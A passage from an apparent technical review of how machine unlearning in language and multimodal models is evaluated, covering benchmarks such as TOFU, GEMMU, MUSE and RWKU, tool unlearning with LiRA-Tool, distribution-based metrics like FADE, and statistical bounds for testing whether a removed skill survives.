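Another test paired a question about a forgotten TOFU author with one about a retained author. A model retrained without the forgotten authors invented an answer to the first and got the second right. A model trained to refuse forget-set questions refused both, while ECO, in the example given, answered both correctly. On average, refusal training and ECO both did much worse on retained questions when they were paired with forgotten ones. Gradient ascent was more stable, but its score on retained questions was lower to begin with. These experiments date from 2024 and cover particular models and methods, so the sizes of the drops are weak evidence about newer ones. Still, ordinary changes to a prompt, with no attempt to trick the model, were enough to overturn benchmark results.

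In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) present GEMMU, a benchmark with separate training and test examples for multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Its 139 concepts are real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. Each has five training images and ten different test images, and the test questions use new wording. Of the eight earlier multimodal benchmarks the paper compares, five have no such split and three have only a partial one.

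Chew and colleagues applied nine unlearning methods to two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. In a representative run, accuracy on forgotten concepts was lower on the training examples than on the test examples, so reusing the training examples would have overstated forgetting. Accuracy on retained concepts was higher on the training examples, so reuse would have overstated retention too. The gap between training and test accuracy was substantially larger for questions with images than for text-only ones. Five photographs of a concept such as the Tokyo Tower show only a few of the angles and backgrounds in which it can appear.

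Every question also had a text-only version that named the concept. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on multiple-choice questions from the test split.

| Method | Forgotten concepts: image questions | Forgotten concepts: text questions | Retained concepts: image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.8% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| RMU | 2.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |
| SCRUB | 3.1% | 41.2% | 84.1% |
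| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 13.9% | 31.1% | 56.7% |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changes on the retain set | 88.8% | 86.1% | 86.8% |

After RMU, the model still answers text questions nearly as well as before, even though it fails image questions about the same people and places. An audit that used only the image questions would make RMU look very successful, even though the images are new. Chew and colleagues interpret this as RMU breaking the link between a concept's appearance and the knowledge about it. The 2.5% score on image questions is itself suspicious, since the example questions have four options and guessing could give about 25%. A small gap between image and text scores is not enough to show that unlearning worked, since the method in the last row removed almost nothing on either kind of question.

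Testing on a held-out split can still overstate how well a method removes knowledge, because many benchmarks, including TOFU, teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning and then remove them. Chew and colleagues compared invented people and landmarks with real ones. Under NPO, the models' accuracy on the invented ones collapsed within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones fell much more slowly. A method can therefore generalize well to new questions about invented authors and still do badly at removing knowledge from pretraining.

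These experiments used two fairly small models and a single random seed, and they updated only added weights. The test examples concern the same 139 concepts as the training examples, so they measure whether a model has forgotten a landmark, but not whether it has lost a more general skill.

### Different content that needs the same knowledge

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, tested whether forgetting reaches text outside the forget set that a model can nevertheless learn to predict from it. They generate this text, which they call a surrogate dataset, in four steps:

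1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set.
2. Generate new sentences, favouring words to which the fine-tuned copy gives a high probability.
3. Rephrase the sentences repeatedly to move them away from the forget set in the model's internal representation of text.
4. Keep a sentence only if it is fluent, if fine-tuning made it sufficiently more likely, and if it lies far enough from its 100 nearest neighbours in the forget set. "Far enough" means 1.5 times the usual distance between forget-set sentences and their own neighbours.

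If training on the forget set makes a new sentence more likely, the model has generalized from the forget set to that sentence. Jia and colleagues argue that when the aim is to remove knowledge, a good measure should give similar results for the forget set and for such new sentences.

They used NPO and RMU to remove three datasets (a fantasy novel, a collection of toxic comments and the WMDP biology documents) from three language models, which produced 18 unlearned models. They scored each with seven measures, three of which were membership tests, and compared the average scores of the surrogate and forget-set sentences. They called a result inconsistent if the averages differed by more than half a standard deviation, which happened in 61.1% of the comparisons. Counting the results by dataset and direction gives a more mixed picture:

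| Forget set | Surrogates look less forgotten | Surrogates look more forgotten | No large difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 38 | 0 | 4 |
| Toxic comments | 15 | 2 | 25 |
| WMDP biology | 15 | 7 | 20 |

For the novel, nearly every measure overstated how far the forgetting had spread, but the scores for the other two datasets were often similar. Six of the seven reversals for WMDP came from the same membership test, which divides a text's likelihood by a measure of how well the text compresses.

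Jia and colleagues chose the surrogates to be difficult cases, so the 61.1% is not an estimate of how often audits go wrong in practice. When they required only the usual distance for Llama-3, instead of 1.5 times that distance, the differences became much smaller, and some nearly vanished. They regard the method as a way to find counterexamples, for which a single clear failure is enough.

The design makes even the counterexamples harder to interpret. The comparison uses only scores from after unlearning, so sentences that were easier to predict from the start could look less forgotten. The surrogates may well have been easier to predict, since a language model wrote them and the procedure discarded the unlikely ones. Fine-tuning on a fantasy novel may also raise the probability the model assigns to other fantasy prose because of its style, even when that prose contains nothing specific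 to the novel.

An earlier experiment in the same paper has a different problem, which concerns how it interprets a membership test. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on twelve fantasy novels and on fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to unlearn one of the novels. Fan-fiction sentences that were further from the novel in the model's internal representation tended to look less forgotten on Min-K% Prob, the membership test used in MUSE. A membership test is correct to classify these sentences as training data, because the fan fiction had been in the fine-tuning data and nobody had tried to unlearn it, but Jia and colleagues treat the result as a failure of the test. They accept later in the paper that membership tests can't be expected to show whether the model has kept knowledge of the novel's plot and characters.

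### When the training target is enough

Some unlearning requests aim to remove specific data, not a wider capability. Chew and colleagues give the examples of a credit card number and a password, for which testing on the training data may be adequate. A card number is an arbitrary string, so a model can't work it out from a related skill, and how the model does on other card numbers is irrelevant. Jia and colleagues similarly don't require their surrogate test when exact data is deleted for privacy reasons.

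The exemption applies to the target, and to the prompts only if the request concerns one particular prompt. Suppose the forget set contains "Maria's card number is" followed by 16 digits. The auditor can reasonably test for those digits, but the model might still produce them after "Payment details for Maria:" or write them out as words. Singh and colleagues base their strict standard on such cases, since someone who asks to have personal information removed presumably wants it to be unrecoverable however a user phrases the question.

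### Paraphrases on both sides of the audit

Developers can reduce overfitting by including paraphrases in the unlearning data. Each wording of a question produces its own update to the weights. As a simplification, the update for wording k has a part s that all wordings share, because they concern the same fact, and a part e_k specific to that wording. The average over K wordings is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k = s + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k$$

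where g_k is the whole update for wording k. If the specific parts are unrelated and of similar size, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, while s stays the same. With five wordings, the specific part is about 45% of its original size, so more of the change affects what the wordings have in common. But if every paraphrase is about 47 + 38, what they have in common is that sum, and the update may still leave 46 + 39 alone.

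For the main tests on Less Prominent Facts, Singh and colleagues trained every method on five paraphrases of each question. Their own method, JensUn, which trains the model to answer "No idea", reduced accuracy from 76% to 0% under the strict standard. Accuracy fell to 12% with RMU, to 6% with NPO, and only to 32% with a simplified version of NPO. Because all the methods used paraphrases, this comparison doesn't show how much the paraphrases helped, but it shows that they weren't enough to make every method effective.

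The paraphrases in an audit are a fair test only if they differ from those used in unlearning. Suppose the developer and the auditor both ask the same language model to reword a question, and it tends to produce the same 50 versions. If the developer trains on 20 of these and the auditor picks 10 at random, about four of the auditor's prompts will be exact repeats. The other six will still have the model's typical vocabulary and sentence structure. A low score would show that forgetting extends to prompts written in that style, but real users may write quite differently.

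Singh and colleagues partly avoid this by using one model to write the training paraphrases and three others to write the test paraphrases. But all four received the same instructions, and the model that wrote the training paraphrases belongs to Microsoft's Phi family, as does one of the other three. An auditor could make the test differ more from the training by adding questions written by people or prompts in a different format.

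Even a well-separated test set loses its value if developers train on it. Jia and colleagues warn that adding their surrogate sentences to the forget set would be like training on a validation set, and would make evaluation harder without really improving unlearning. Developers can also overfit without training on any audit prompt, if they choose settings by their audit score. Settings can change which method performs better. Chew and colleagues found that RMU clearly beat one version of gradient ascent at a learning rate of 10^−5 but lost to it by a wide margin at 5 × 10^−5. To avoid overfitting to the audit, GEMMU's settings were chosen using only the training examples.

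The same thing can happen when a developer submits many versions of a model to one audit. Suppose the audit has 50 held-out prompts, and the developer submits 20 unlearned models, each of which would answer 30% of all such prompts correctly. Each model's score has a standard error of about 6.5 points. If the errors are roughly independent, the lowest of the 20 scores will be around 18%. The developer could report that model as a clear improvement, but its expected accuracy on 50 new prompts would still be 30%.

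## Can a membership test be adapted to measure a skill?

An ordinary membership test uses examples from the forget set, so it can miss a surviving skill, just like an audit that reuses the prompts from unlearning. A possible remedy is to apply the same test statistics to new examples of the skill. Cheng and Amiri (2025) tried this in *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* with language models that use software tools.

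Such a model answers some requests by writing a call to an API, an interface through which one program can run another. Given the question "What is 47 + 38?", it might write add(47, 38) and let a calculator compute the sum. It learns this from demonstrations that pair a user's query with the right call. Its developer may later want it to forget a tool, for instance if a hospital's API turns out to expose patient records, or if a code library has renamed its functions and the model still writes the old names. Cheng and Amiri argue that forbidding the tool in the prompt isn't enough, since models don't always follow instructions and an attacker can get around those instructions.

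### Why forgetting a tool differs from forgetting examples

Under measures of verbatim memorisation, a model that rewords a training response has partly forgotten it. But the model can still use the tool if the reworded response contains a working call. A model might also repeat most of a training response word for word but get the call wrong, and so be unable to use the tool. Cheng and Amiri therefore describe the task as removing knowledge or skill, and measure removal by how often the model completes tasks that need the tool. They add that the developer doesn't need every original demonstration, because other examples of the tool's use can serve as the forget set.

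Their unlearning method, ToolDelete, has three aims. It should remove knowledge of the chosen tools, keep knowledge of the others, and preserve general abilities such as writing text and code. Let f₀ be the language model before any tool training, f the model that has learned all the tools, and f′ the model after unlearning. If g(f, t) is the amount that model f knows about tool t, the first aim requires

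$$\mathbb{E}_{t \in T_f}\big[g(f_0,t) - g(f',t)\big] \ge 0$$

where T_f is the set of tools to forget. On average, f′ must know no more about these tools than f₀ did. For the retained tools, f′ should know almost exactly as much as f, and on general tasks it should do about as well as f₀.

To achieve the first aim, ToolDelete gives f₀ the queries about the forgotten tools and trains f′ to respond as f₀ does. One version uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the other uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of f₀'s response relative to the original response. ToolDelete also trains f′ on demonstrations of retained tools, and it protects general abilities with task arithmetic, which adds and subtracts differences between models' weights.

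The first condition requires more than deleting data. A model retrained without the forgotten tools is still trained on the retained ones, which may teach it how to use similar tools, whereas f₀ has had no tool training. But the condition applies only to the average across tools. If f₀ scores 20% for knowledge of each of two tools, an unlearned model that scores 0% for one and 40% for the other satisfies the condition, even if the second tool is the dangerous one.

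### From a training example to a tool

Cheng and Amiri's test, LiRA-Tool, adapts the likelihood ratio attack by replacing the single training example with a collection of query–response pairs about a tool. In outline, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the tool's name and documentation and writes new pairs, called shadow samples. Its prompt includes a worked example, in which a request for pictures of dancing cats leads to a call that loads an image generator. The prompt asks for a user request that needs the tool, the correct call with the correct arguments, and as much variety in phrasing and style as possible.
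2. The tester adds these pairs to the tool's training demonstrations.
3. As in LiRA, shadow models provide two distributions of the loss, one for models with the tool and one for models without it. Cheng and Amiri trained theirs with forget sets of size 1, 5, 10 and 20.
4. The tester computes the target model's loss on the collection and compares its likelihood under the two distributions.

With ℓ_t for the target model's loss on the pairs about tool t, the ratio has the form

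$$\Lambda(t) = \frac{p(\ell_t \mid \text{tool present})}{p(\ell_t \mid \text{tool absent})}$$

In a conference poster, Cheng and Amiri describe the change as moving from the membership of data to the membership of tool-related data. Kurmanji and colleagues' adaptation of LiRA for unlearning still tests individual examples from the forget set.

The new pairs are meant to keep the score from depending on a few training prompts. If a model has learned to fail only on the requests in its forget set, its loss will be high on the training demonstrations but low on the GPT-4 samples. With enough varied samples, the total should show that the model can still use the tool.

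In an invented example, models trained on the calculator have an average loss of 0.20 on the collection (standard deviation 0.05), and models not trained on the calculator average 0.90 (standard deviation 0.20). An unlearned model with a loss of 0.25 then has a ratio of about 480, which is strong evidence that it can still use the calculator.

### What the experiments found

Cheng and Amiri tested ToolDelete on three collections of tools, each with a publicly available model of about seven billion parameters that had been fine-tuned on it. ToolAlpaca has 495 tools and 3,975 training examples. ToolBench, which was used to train ToolLLaMA, has more than 16,000 real APIs. API-Bench, which was used to train Gorilla, consists of APIs that load machine-learning models. They chose between 2% and 20% of the tools at random for unlearning and compared ToolDelete with retraining and nine existing methods.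 They also report success in unlearning tools from chosen categories.

The table gives the main results for ToolAlpaca with 20% of the tools forgotten. The first three columns show scores on tasks that depend on tools, and the fourth shows the average score on tests of general ability. The last column is LiRA-Tool's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, where lower is better. In-context unlearning (ICUL) leaves the weights unchanged and puts examples with corrupted answers in the prompt.

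| Method | Forgotten tools | Retained tools | Test set | General ability | LiRA-Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.7 | 73.1 | 60.0 | 24.1 | not reported |
| Retraining | 38.5 | 71.8 | 52.1 | 21.3 | 0.15 |
| Gradient ascent | 34.6 | 51.4 | 33.3 | 14.5 | 0.21 |
| ICUL | 58.3 | 74.8 | 49.1 | 7.3 | 0.18 |
| NPO | 30.1 | 66.9 | 50.8 | 19.2 | not reported |
| ToolDelete with SFT | 30.5 | 72.1 | 52.7 | 23.6 | close to retraining |
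| ToolDelete with DPO | 28.7 | 75.1 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 0.14 |

ToolDelete scores low on the forgotten tools and high elsewhere. NPO scores about as low on the forgotten tools but also scores lower on the retained ones. When Cheng and Amiri removed the step that trains the model to respond as f₀ does, the SFT version's score on the forgotten tools rose from 30.5 to 65.3, so this step accounts for most of the forgetting. The results for ToolLLaMA are similar. The original model scores 76.0 on the forgotten tools, the retrained model 42.3, and ToolDelete with DPO 38.7. The appendix prints the ToolLLaMA table twice, the second time apparently in place of the results for Gorilla.

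A model retrained without the forgotten tools still scores 38.5 on them, presumably because it can produce some calls from its general knowledge or from similar tools. Cheng and Amiri count ToolDelete's lower score as an improvement. This is reasonable if the aim is to remove the skill, but ToolDelete removes too much if the aim is to match a model never trained on the data.

ICUL forgot more than gradient ascent according to LiRA-Tool (0.18 against 0.21), but less according to the task scores (58.3 against 34.6). However, the paper doesn't compare LiRA-Tool with the original LiRA on the same models, so it doesn't show that testing a collection of new examples changes the ranking of methods.

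One possible explanation is that gradient ascent taught the model to fail mainly on its training prompts, so it could still use the tools on the new samples. But its test-set score also fell, from 60.0 to 33.3, so the damage had spread well beyond those prompts. Another is that ICUL's corrupted examples made the model less confident in correct calls without stopping it from writing them. The task score on the GPT-4 samples and the loss on each group of samples could help to decide between these explanations, but Cheng and Amiri report neither.

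The result for retraining is also puzzling. The retrained model was never trained on demonstrations of the forgotten tools, so if those tools were otherwise comparable to the tools used to set the false-positive rate, LiRA-Tool should flag about 1% of them, but it flags 15%. The two groups of tools may not be comparable, or the retrained model may handle some forgotten tools so well that they look like tools it was trained on. Either way, the difference between 15% for retraining and 14% for ToolDelete means little. If Cheng and Amiri calculated the rates over the 99 forgotten tools in ToolAlpaca, the difference is about one tool.

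### What LiRA-Tool leaves open

LiRA-Tool depends heavily on how well GPT-4's samples represent the way people use a tool. Cheng and Amiri acknowledge that these shadow samples may not capture the full complexity of the original data. If GPT-4 writes mostly short requests that explicitly name the tool's function, the test may miss a model that still uses the tool when it is needed halfway through a long task. GPT-4 also writes the reference responses, so if it misreads the documentation, a model that writes the correct call will have a high loss on them.

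ToolDelete can unlearn from shadow samples when the original demonstrations are unavailable. In the paper, this worked about as well, with forgotten-tool scores of 30.1 and 28.0. If the auditor then runs LiRA-Tool with samples from the same GPT-4 prompt, the test has the same weakness as an audit that uses paraphrases from the developer's own generator.

A second difficulty is that LiRA-Tool measures the loss on a reference call, which may not indicate whether the model completes the task. Suppose the correct call has ten tokens, and the model always writes the token it considers most likely. Model A gives nine of the correct tokens a probability of 0.99 and the last one 0.40, but it gives a wrong token 0.50 in that last position. Model B gives every correct token a probability of 0.80. Their average losses are

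$$\ell_A = \frac{-9\log 0.99 - \log 0.40}{10} \approx 0.10, \qquad \ell_B = -\log 0.80 \approx 0.22$$

Model A has the lower loss but always gets the call wrong, while model B always gets it right. A correct answer can also have a high loss if it differs from the reference. For example, add(38, 47) gives the same sum as add(47, 38). Running the call and checking the result avoids both errors.

The loss is also close to what some unlearning methods optimise. The DPO version of ToolDelete trains the model to prefer f₀'s response to the original one, which tends to make the original calls less likely whether or not the model could still use the tool in another way. Cheng and Amiri found that responses from a randomly initialised network could replace those of f₀, with forgotten-tool scores of 29.8 and 27.5. Training a model to imitate such a network can stop it from writing correct calls, but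 that isn't good evidence that the model has lost the underlying knowledge.

Like U-LiRA, LiRA-Tool can miss a surviving skill if the comparison models learned it from other data. In the invented example, suppose the models without the calculator have learned to use a second one that works almost the same way. Their average loss on the first calculator's samples might be 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The unlearned model's loss is still 0.25, but its ratio falls from about 480 to 0.6, which slightly favours the conclusion that the tool is absent. The auditor therefore still has to check how well the comparison models can use the tool.

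Testers could check LiRA-Tool on models whose abilities they already know. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) tests 12 unlearning metrics this way on versions of a small Llama model. It checks whether each metric separates models that have the target knowledge from models that don't, and whether its score stays reliable after changes such as quantization, which stores the weights with less precision. Cheng and Amiri report no comparable check. They also give no LiRA-Tool score for the original model, so it is unclear how well the test detects tools before unlearning.

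### Comparing whole distributions

TOFU's forget quality compares an unlearned model directly with a retrained one, and needs only one of each. Maini and colleagues chose this design because a method proposed for a 2023 unlearning competition would have required more than 500 copies of the model. The ratio it uses, called the truth ratio, is defined for each question q about a forgotten author as

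$$R(q) = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where ã is a paraphrase of the right answer, the âᵢ are five wrong answers in a similar format, and |a| is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents keep long answers from looking unlikely merely because they are long. A model that knows the answer should have a low ratio. Maini and colleagues prefer this ratio to the probability of the right answer because two models retrained with different random seeds may give that answer different probabilities.

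For any value x, let F_U(x) and F_R(x) be the shares of questions with a ratio of at most x in the unlearned and retrained models. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D = \sup_x |F_U(x) - F_R(x)|$$

With n questions for each model, the p-value is approximately 2exp(−nD²). The test passed some checks. Comparing models trained on different retain sets gave p-values between 0.77 and 0.99 on forgotten questions, while comparing a model trained on all the authors with one trained on 90% of them gave about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. None of the four unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried on Llama-2-7B reached a p-value above 0.01 when forgetting 1% of the authors.

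With few questions, the test can easily miss a difference. If D is 0.2, the formula gives a p-value of 0.40 with the 40 questions in TOFU's 1% task, but about 2 × 10⁻⁷ with the 400 in its 10% task. *TULIP* (2026) still uses forget quality, including on a forget set of 20 questions about a sales contract. With 20 questions, a model can pass at the usual 5% level even if D is 0.4.

As with PrivLeak, a badly damaged model can also score well. Here, both it and the retrained model may assign similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers. Maini and colleagues therefore recommend reading forget quality together with a measure of general usefulness. The test also compares the ratios without pairing them by question, so a model could match the reference model's distribution while knowing a different half of the answers.

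Because forget quality depends on the reference answers, a failed attempt at unlearning can look like progress. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a Llama model forget 1% of the authors. The logarithm of the p-value rose from −20.73 to −5.03, although the model still reproduced original answers word for word. When they replaced the paraphrased answers in the formula with the original ones, the logarithm was −31.05. They describe these as base-10 logarithms, but with 40 questions per model the smallest possible p-value is about 2 × 10⁻²³, so −31.05 can't be on that scale. If they are natural logarithms, −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007. The apparent improvement is misleading, even though the model still fails the test at the 5% level on either scale.

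Cho and colleagues propose a measure that uses no fixed answers, called FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence). They sample 100 answers to each question from both models and compare the probabilities that the two models give them:

$$\mathrm{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_R}\!\left[\log \frac{p_R(x)}{p_U(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_U}\!\left[\log \frac{p_U(x)}{p_R(x)}\right]$$

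Here p_R and p_U are the retrained and unlearned models' probabilities for an answer to the given question. FADE is 0 if the two models give every answer the same probability. Retraining with different random seeds shows how large FADE can be by chance.

None of the five unlearning methods they tested on TOFU came close to that baseline, and gradient ascent moved further away as unlearning continued. For example, when asked what a fictitious author's father did for a living, the retrained models made plausible guesses, such as a dermatologist in Taipei, but the model unlearned with gradient ascent repeated the word "narratives".

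The same problem appears in image generation, where the fixed reference is a classifier that recognises artistic styles. After the EDiff method was used to unlearn Van Gogh's style, the classifier failed to recognise that style in 98% of the pictures. Yet FADE rose from 108 for the original model to 328 for the unlearned one, while it was about 2 between two retrained models. The retrained models drew in a consistent but incorrect style, whereas EDiff's pictures had hardly any style.

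FADE is a good measure of whether a model behaves like the retrained reference, but not of whether it has lost a skill. Suppose a model retrained without any addition examples answers "85" to 47 + 38 only 2% of the time and otherwise gives a wrong number. A model that can still add answers "85" 97% of the time. If both models spread their wrong answers in the same way, FADE is about 7. A third model replies "I don't know" in all but one case in a million, while the retrained model gives that reply only once in a million. FADE is then at least 27, so the model that refuses scores as much less similar to the reference than the model that can still add.

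Cho and colleagues compute FADE mainly on forget-set questions, but an auditor could also compute it on new tasks, such as unseen sums or requests that need a forgotten tool. A value near 0 would mean that the unlearned model does about as well on those tasks as the retrained model, which may still be able to do them.

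## How can a capability be tested directly?

An auditor can test whether a model can still add by asking it to do sums that were not in the forget set. Yoon and colleagues recommend held-out tasks like this whenever a forget set may have taught a transferable skill. They distinguish these tasks, which should target that particular skill, from the usual checks of general usefulness.

### Building the test

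"Addition" is too vague to sample from, so the auditor must first define a class of tasks, such as adding two whole numbers from 10 to 99. This class contains 8,100 ordered pairs (90 × 90), and the auditor can draw test sums from those that remain after removing the 1,000 forgotten pairs and their reversals. The definition limits what the result can show. A model that failed every sum in this class might still total a shopping bill correctly if the bill's format prompts it to calculate in another way.

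The auditor then varies the form of the tasks. The same kind of sum can appear as digits, in an English sentence, in French, or as one step of a longer problem, such as working out the change from a €20 note.

The score should record whether the model completed the task. For sums, a program can check the final number and accept both "85" and "eighty-five". For a coding skill, it can run the code. Grading errors make very low success rates hard to measure. If the grader wrongly passes 1% of failures, a model that never succeeds will appear to succeed about 30 times in 3,000 tasks.

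Finally, the auditor gives the same tasks to the original model and to a model that never had the skill. The original model's score shows whether the test can detect the skill, while the other model's score shows how well a model can do through guessing and unrelated knowledge. If training a model without the skill is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as the strongest checkpoint saved before the forget set entered training, or a retraining study at smaller scale. They ask researchers to state what the substitute does and doesn't approximate.

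Suppose that only the 1,000 examples taught the company's model to add, and the test gives these results:

| New tasks | Original model | After unlearning | Never trained on additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums written as in the forget set | 96% | 4% | 3% |
| Sums in English sentences | 93% | 9% | 3% |
| Sums in French | 90% | 41% | 2% |
| Bills with five items | 71% | 18% | 0% |

The unlearned model has kept much of its ability to add in French, but an overall average could hide this. If the first kind of task made up 85% of the test and each other kind made up 5%, the unlearned model would score 6.8% and the model never trained on additions would score 2.8%. Those scores might look close enough for the unlearned model to pass.

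### What zero successes can show

Even if the unlearned model fails every task, its true success rate may not be zero. If it succeeds on a random task with probability p, it fails n independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

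If the model has no successes, the upper bound on its success rate is about 3% after 100 tasks and about 0.1% after 3,000. One success in 3,000 tasks would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

A small success rate can still matter to someone who can try many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
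|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A model that passed the 100-task test could therefore have up to a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The user also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. That is easy if the task is to write a program that runs, but harder if it is to recall a date.

The table assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. An average of 0.1% could also mean that the model always succeeds on one task in 1,000 and never on the rest, in which case repeating a failed task won't help. The auditor can tell these situations apart by running each task several times. Rewording tasks may also add little information. If the model either can or can't do a given sum however it is worded, 3,000 prompts made from 30 rewordings of each of 100 sums provide little more information than 100 prompts,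 and the bound stays near 3%.

The test must also generate answers in much the same way as the deployed model. Many audits always pick the model's most probable next word so that the results are reproducible. Suppose that, when given a sum whose answer is 85, a model assigns a probability of 0.55 to "I don't know" and 0.40 to "85". It would get the sum wrong in every such audit, but if the deployed version samples from these probabilities, it would get the sum right 40% of the time.

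The bound on the model's success rate applies only to the distribution of tasks the auditor sampled from. If 1% of users' requests are in a language the test left out, and the model succeeds on all of them, its success rate in use is at least 1%, even if it failed all 3,000 test tasks.

### Finding gaps and overlaps in the questions

Auditors can look for missing material systematically if the target is a body of facts. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, developed a method called LUCID and applied it to MUSE's news and Harry Potter tasks, which have 100 knowledge questions each. LUCID works in three steps:

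1. A language model trained to extract facts converts the forget and retain texts into triples, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School).
2. The method removes every triple from the forget list that also appears in the retain list, since a model may legitimately keep those facts.
3. For each remaining fact, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, receives the triple and its source passage and writes questions with reference answers, about four per fact.

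| | News | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|
| Facts extracted from the forget text | 24,763 | 41,123 |
| Of these, also in the retain text | 31.7% | 33.7% |
| Facts covered by MUSE's questions | 193 (0.78%) | 2,922 (7.11%) |
| Of these, not in the retain text | 102 | 473 |
| Questions that LUCID generated | 69,609 | 111,855 |

MUSE's questions cover almost none of the facts. The true coverage is probably even lower, because Jiang and colleagues counted a fact as covered if both of its entities matched entities in the questions, even if no question was about how they were related. Of the Harry Potter facts that the questions do cover, 84% also appear in the retain text.

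On the news task, including the overlapping facts raised the average ROUGE score (word overlap with the reference answers) by 19.7% to 26.1%, depending on the unlearning method. A higher ROUGE score on forget-set questions means the model appears to remember more, so including these facts made unlearning look less effective. Jiang and colleagues conclude the opposite, that overlapping facts can make unlearning look more effective than it is.

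LUCID revealed over 100 times as many remembered answers as MUSE, but it has about 700 times as many questions on the news articles, so rates are more informative. Before unlearning, the model reproduced the reference answer in full for 33% of MUSE's questions and 6.7% of LUCID's. Unlearning with a version of gradient ascent reduced the number of such answers by 45% on MUSE's questions but by only 21% on LUCID's. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because MUSE has only 100 questions.

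In one Harry Potter experiment, the model reproduced none of MUSE's 100 reference answers in full after NPO combined with training on the retain set. By the 3/n bound, this result is compatible with a rate of up to 3%. On LUCID's questions, the rate was 1.3%.

The generated questions have faults too. Jiang and colleagues checked 100 passages from each dataset by hand and found that only 76% of the extracted news facts and 61% of the Harry Potter facts were accurate. The comparison also includes no retrained model, so some correct answers may be guesses or come from knowledge the model learned outside the forget set.

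A skill has no finite list of facts to extract, but an auditor can divide the tasks into types. For example, addition problems with three lengths of number, with or without carrying, in four formats and three languages, fall into 72 types. Spreading 3,000 tasks evenly over them gives about 42 of each. If the model fails every task of one type, the upper bound on its success rate for that type is about 7%, much weaker than the 0.1% bound for the whole test. An auditor who suspects that a skill has survived in one form needs many more tasks of that type.

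### Telling inability from refusal

A low success rate doesn't show why a model failed. Suppose two models each get 50 of 1,000 new sums right. The first refuses 945 and gets 50 of the remaining 55 right, while the second attempts all 1,000. Both have an accuracy of 5%, but the first succeeds on 91% of its attempts. The first model can clearly add, unless it attempted only unusually easy sums. The auditor should record refusals separately from wrong answers.

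Wrong answers can also reveal the skill. A model whose answer to every sum is one too high, such as 86 for 46 + 39 or 72 for 50 + 21, has an accuracy of zero, but it must be adding to do this. Errors from a model that can't add would be much less regular.

Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, showed how different kinds of behaviour can produce similar forgetting scores. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and a reward function scores them. Answer i, with reward rᵢ, receives the advantage

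$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that prompt and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If every answer gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This often happened with the larger models, which nearly always gave away facts about the target. In the main experiments, the researchers therefore began with some ordinary fine-tuning on answers that discussed a neighbouring topic instead.

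The targets were ten famous people from RWKU, including Karl Marx and Serena Williams, and the models were versions of Qwen2.5 with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Balbastre and colleagues compared four rewards:

- The keyword reward is 1 if the answer contains none of a list of terms associated with the person, and 0 otherwise.
- The anti-refusal reward also requires the answer to avoid these terms, but pays more if a classifier judges that the answer isn't a refusal.
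- The broad-answer reward is highest when a language model judges that the answer is useful on the wider topic and reveals nothing specific to the person.
- The refusal reward rises with the classifier's estimate that the answer is a refusal.

They then gave each model 60 held-out prompts about its target. A separate language model labelled the answers for six properties, including whether they revealed facts about the person, whether they were useful on the wider topic, and whether they refused or avoided the question. An answer could have several labels. These are the median results over the ten people for the model with 3 billion parameters:

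| Reward | Reveals facts about the person | Useful on the wider topic | Refuses or avoids the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 32.5% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Anti-refusal | 45.0% | 95.0% | 32.5% |
| Broad answer | 1.7% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Refusal | 0.0% | 6.7% | 100.0% |

RWKU's forgetting score improved under all four rewards. The median fall in overlap with the reference answers was similar for the anti-refusal reward (0.22) and the refusal reward (0.26). Yet one of these two models revealed facts on nearly half of the held-out prompts, while the other almost never did. There was little sign of this difference in the RWKU scores.

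Automatic refusal detectors can miss refusals and can also mistake other answers for refusals. In a run without the preliminary fine-tuning, a model answered a question about Marx by apologising and citing an "Edict on Maintaining Internet Information Security", which the training classifier labelled a non-refusal. Another model, rewarded for refusing, answered a question about Marlon Brando's acting technique with "This method is transformative." The classifier labelled that a refusal.

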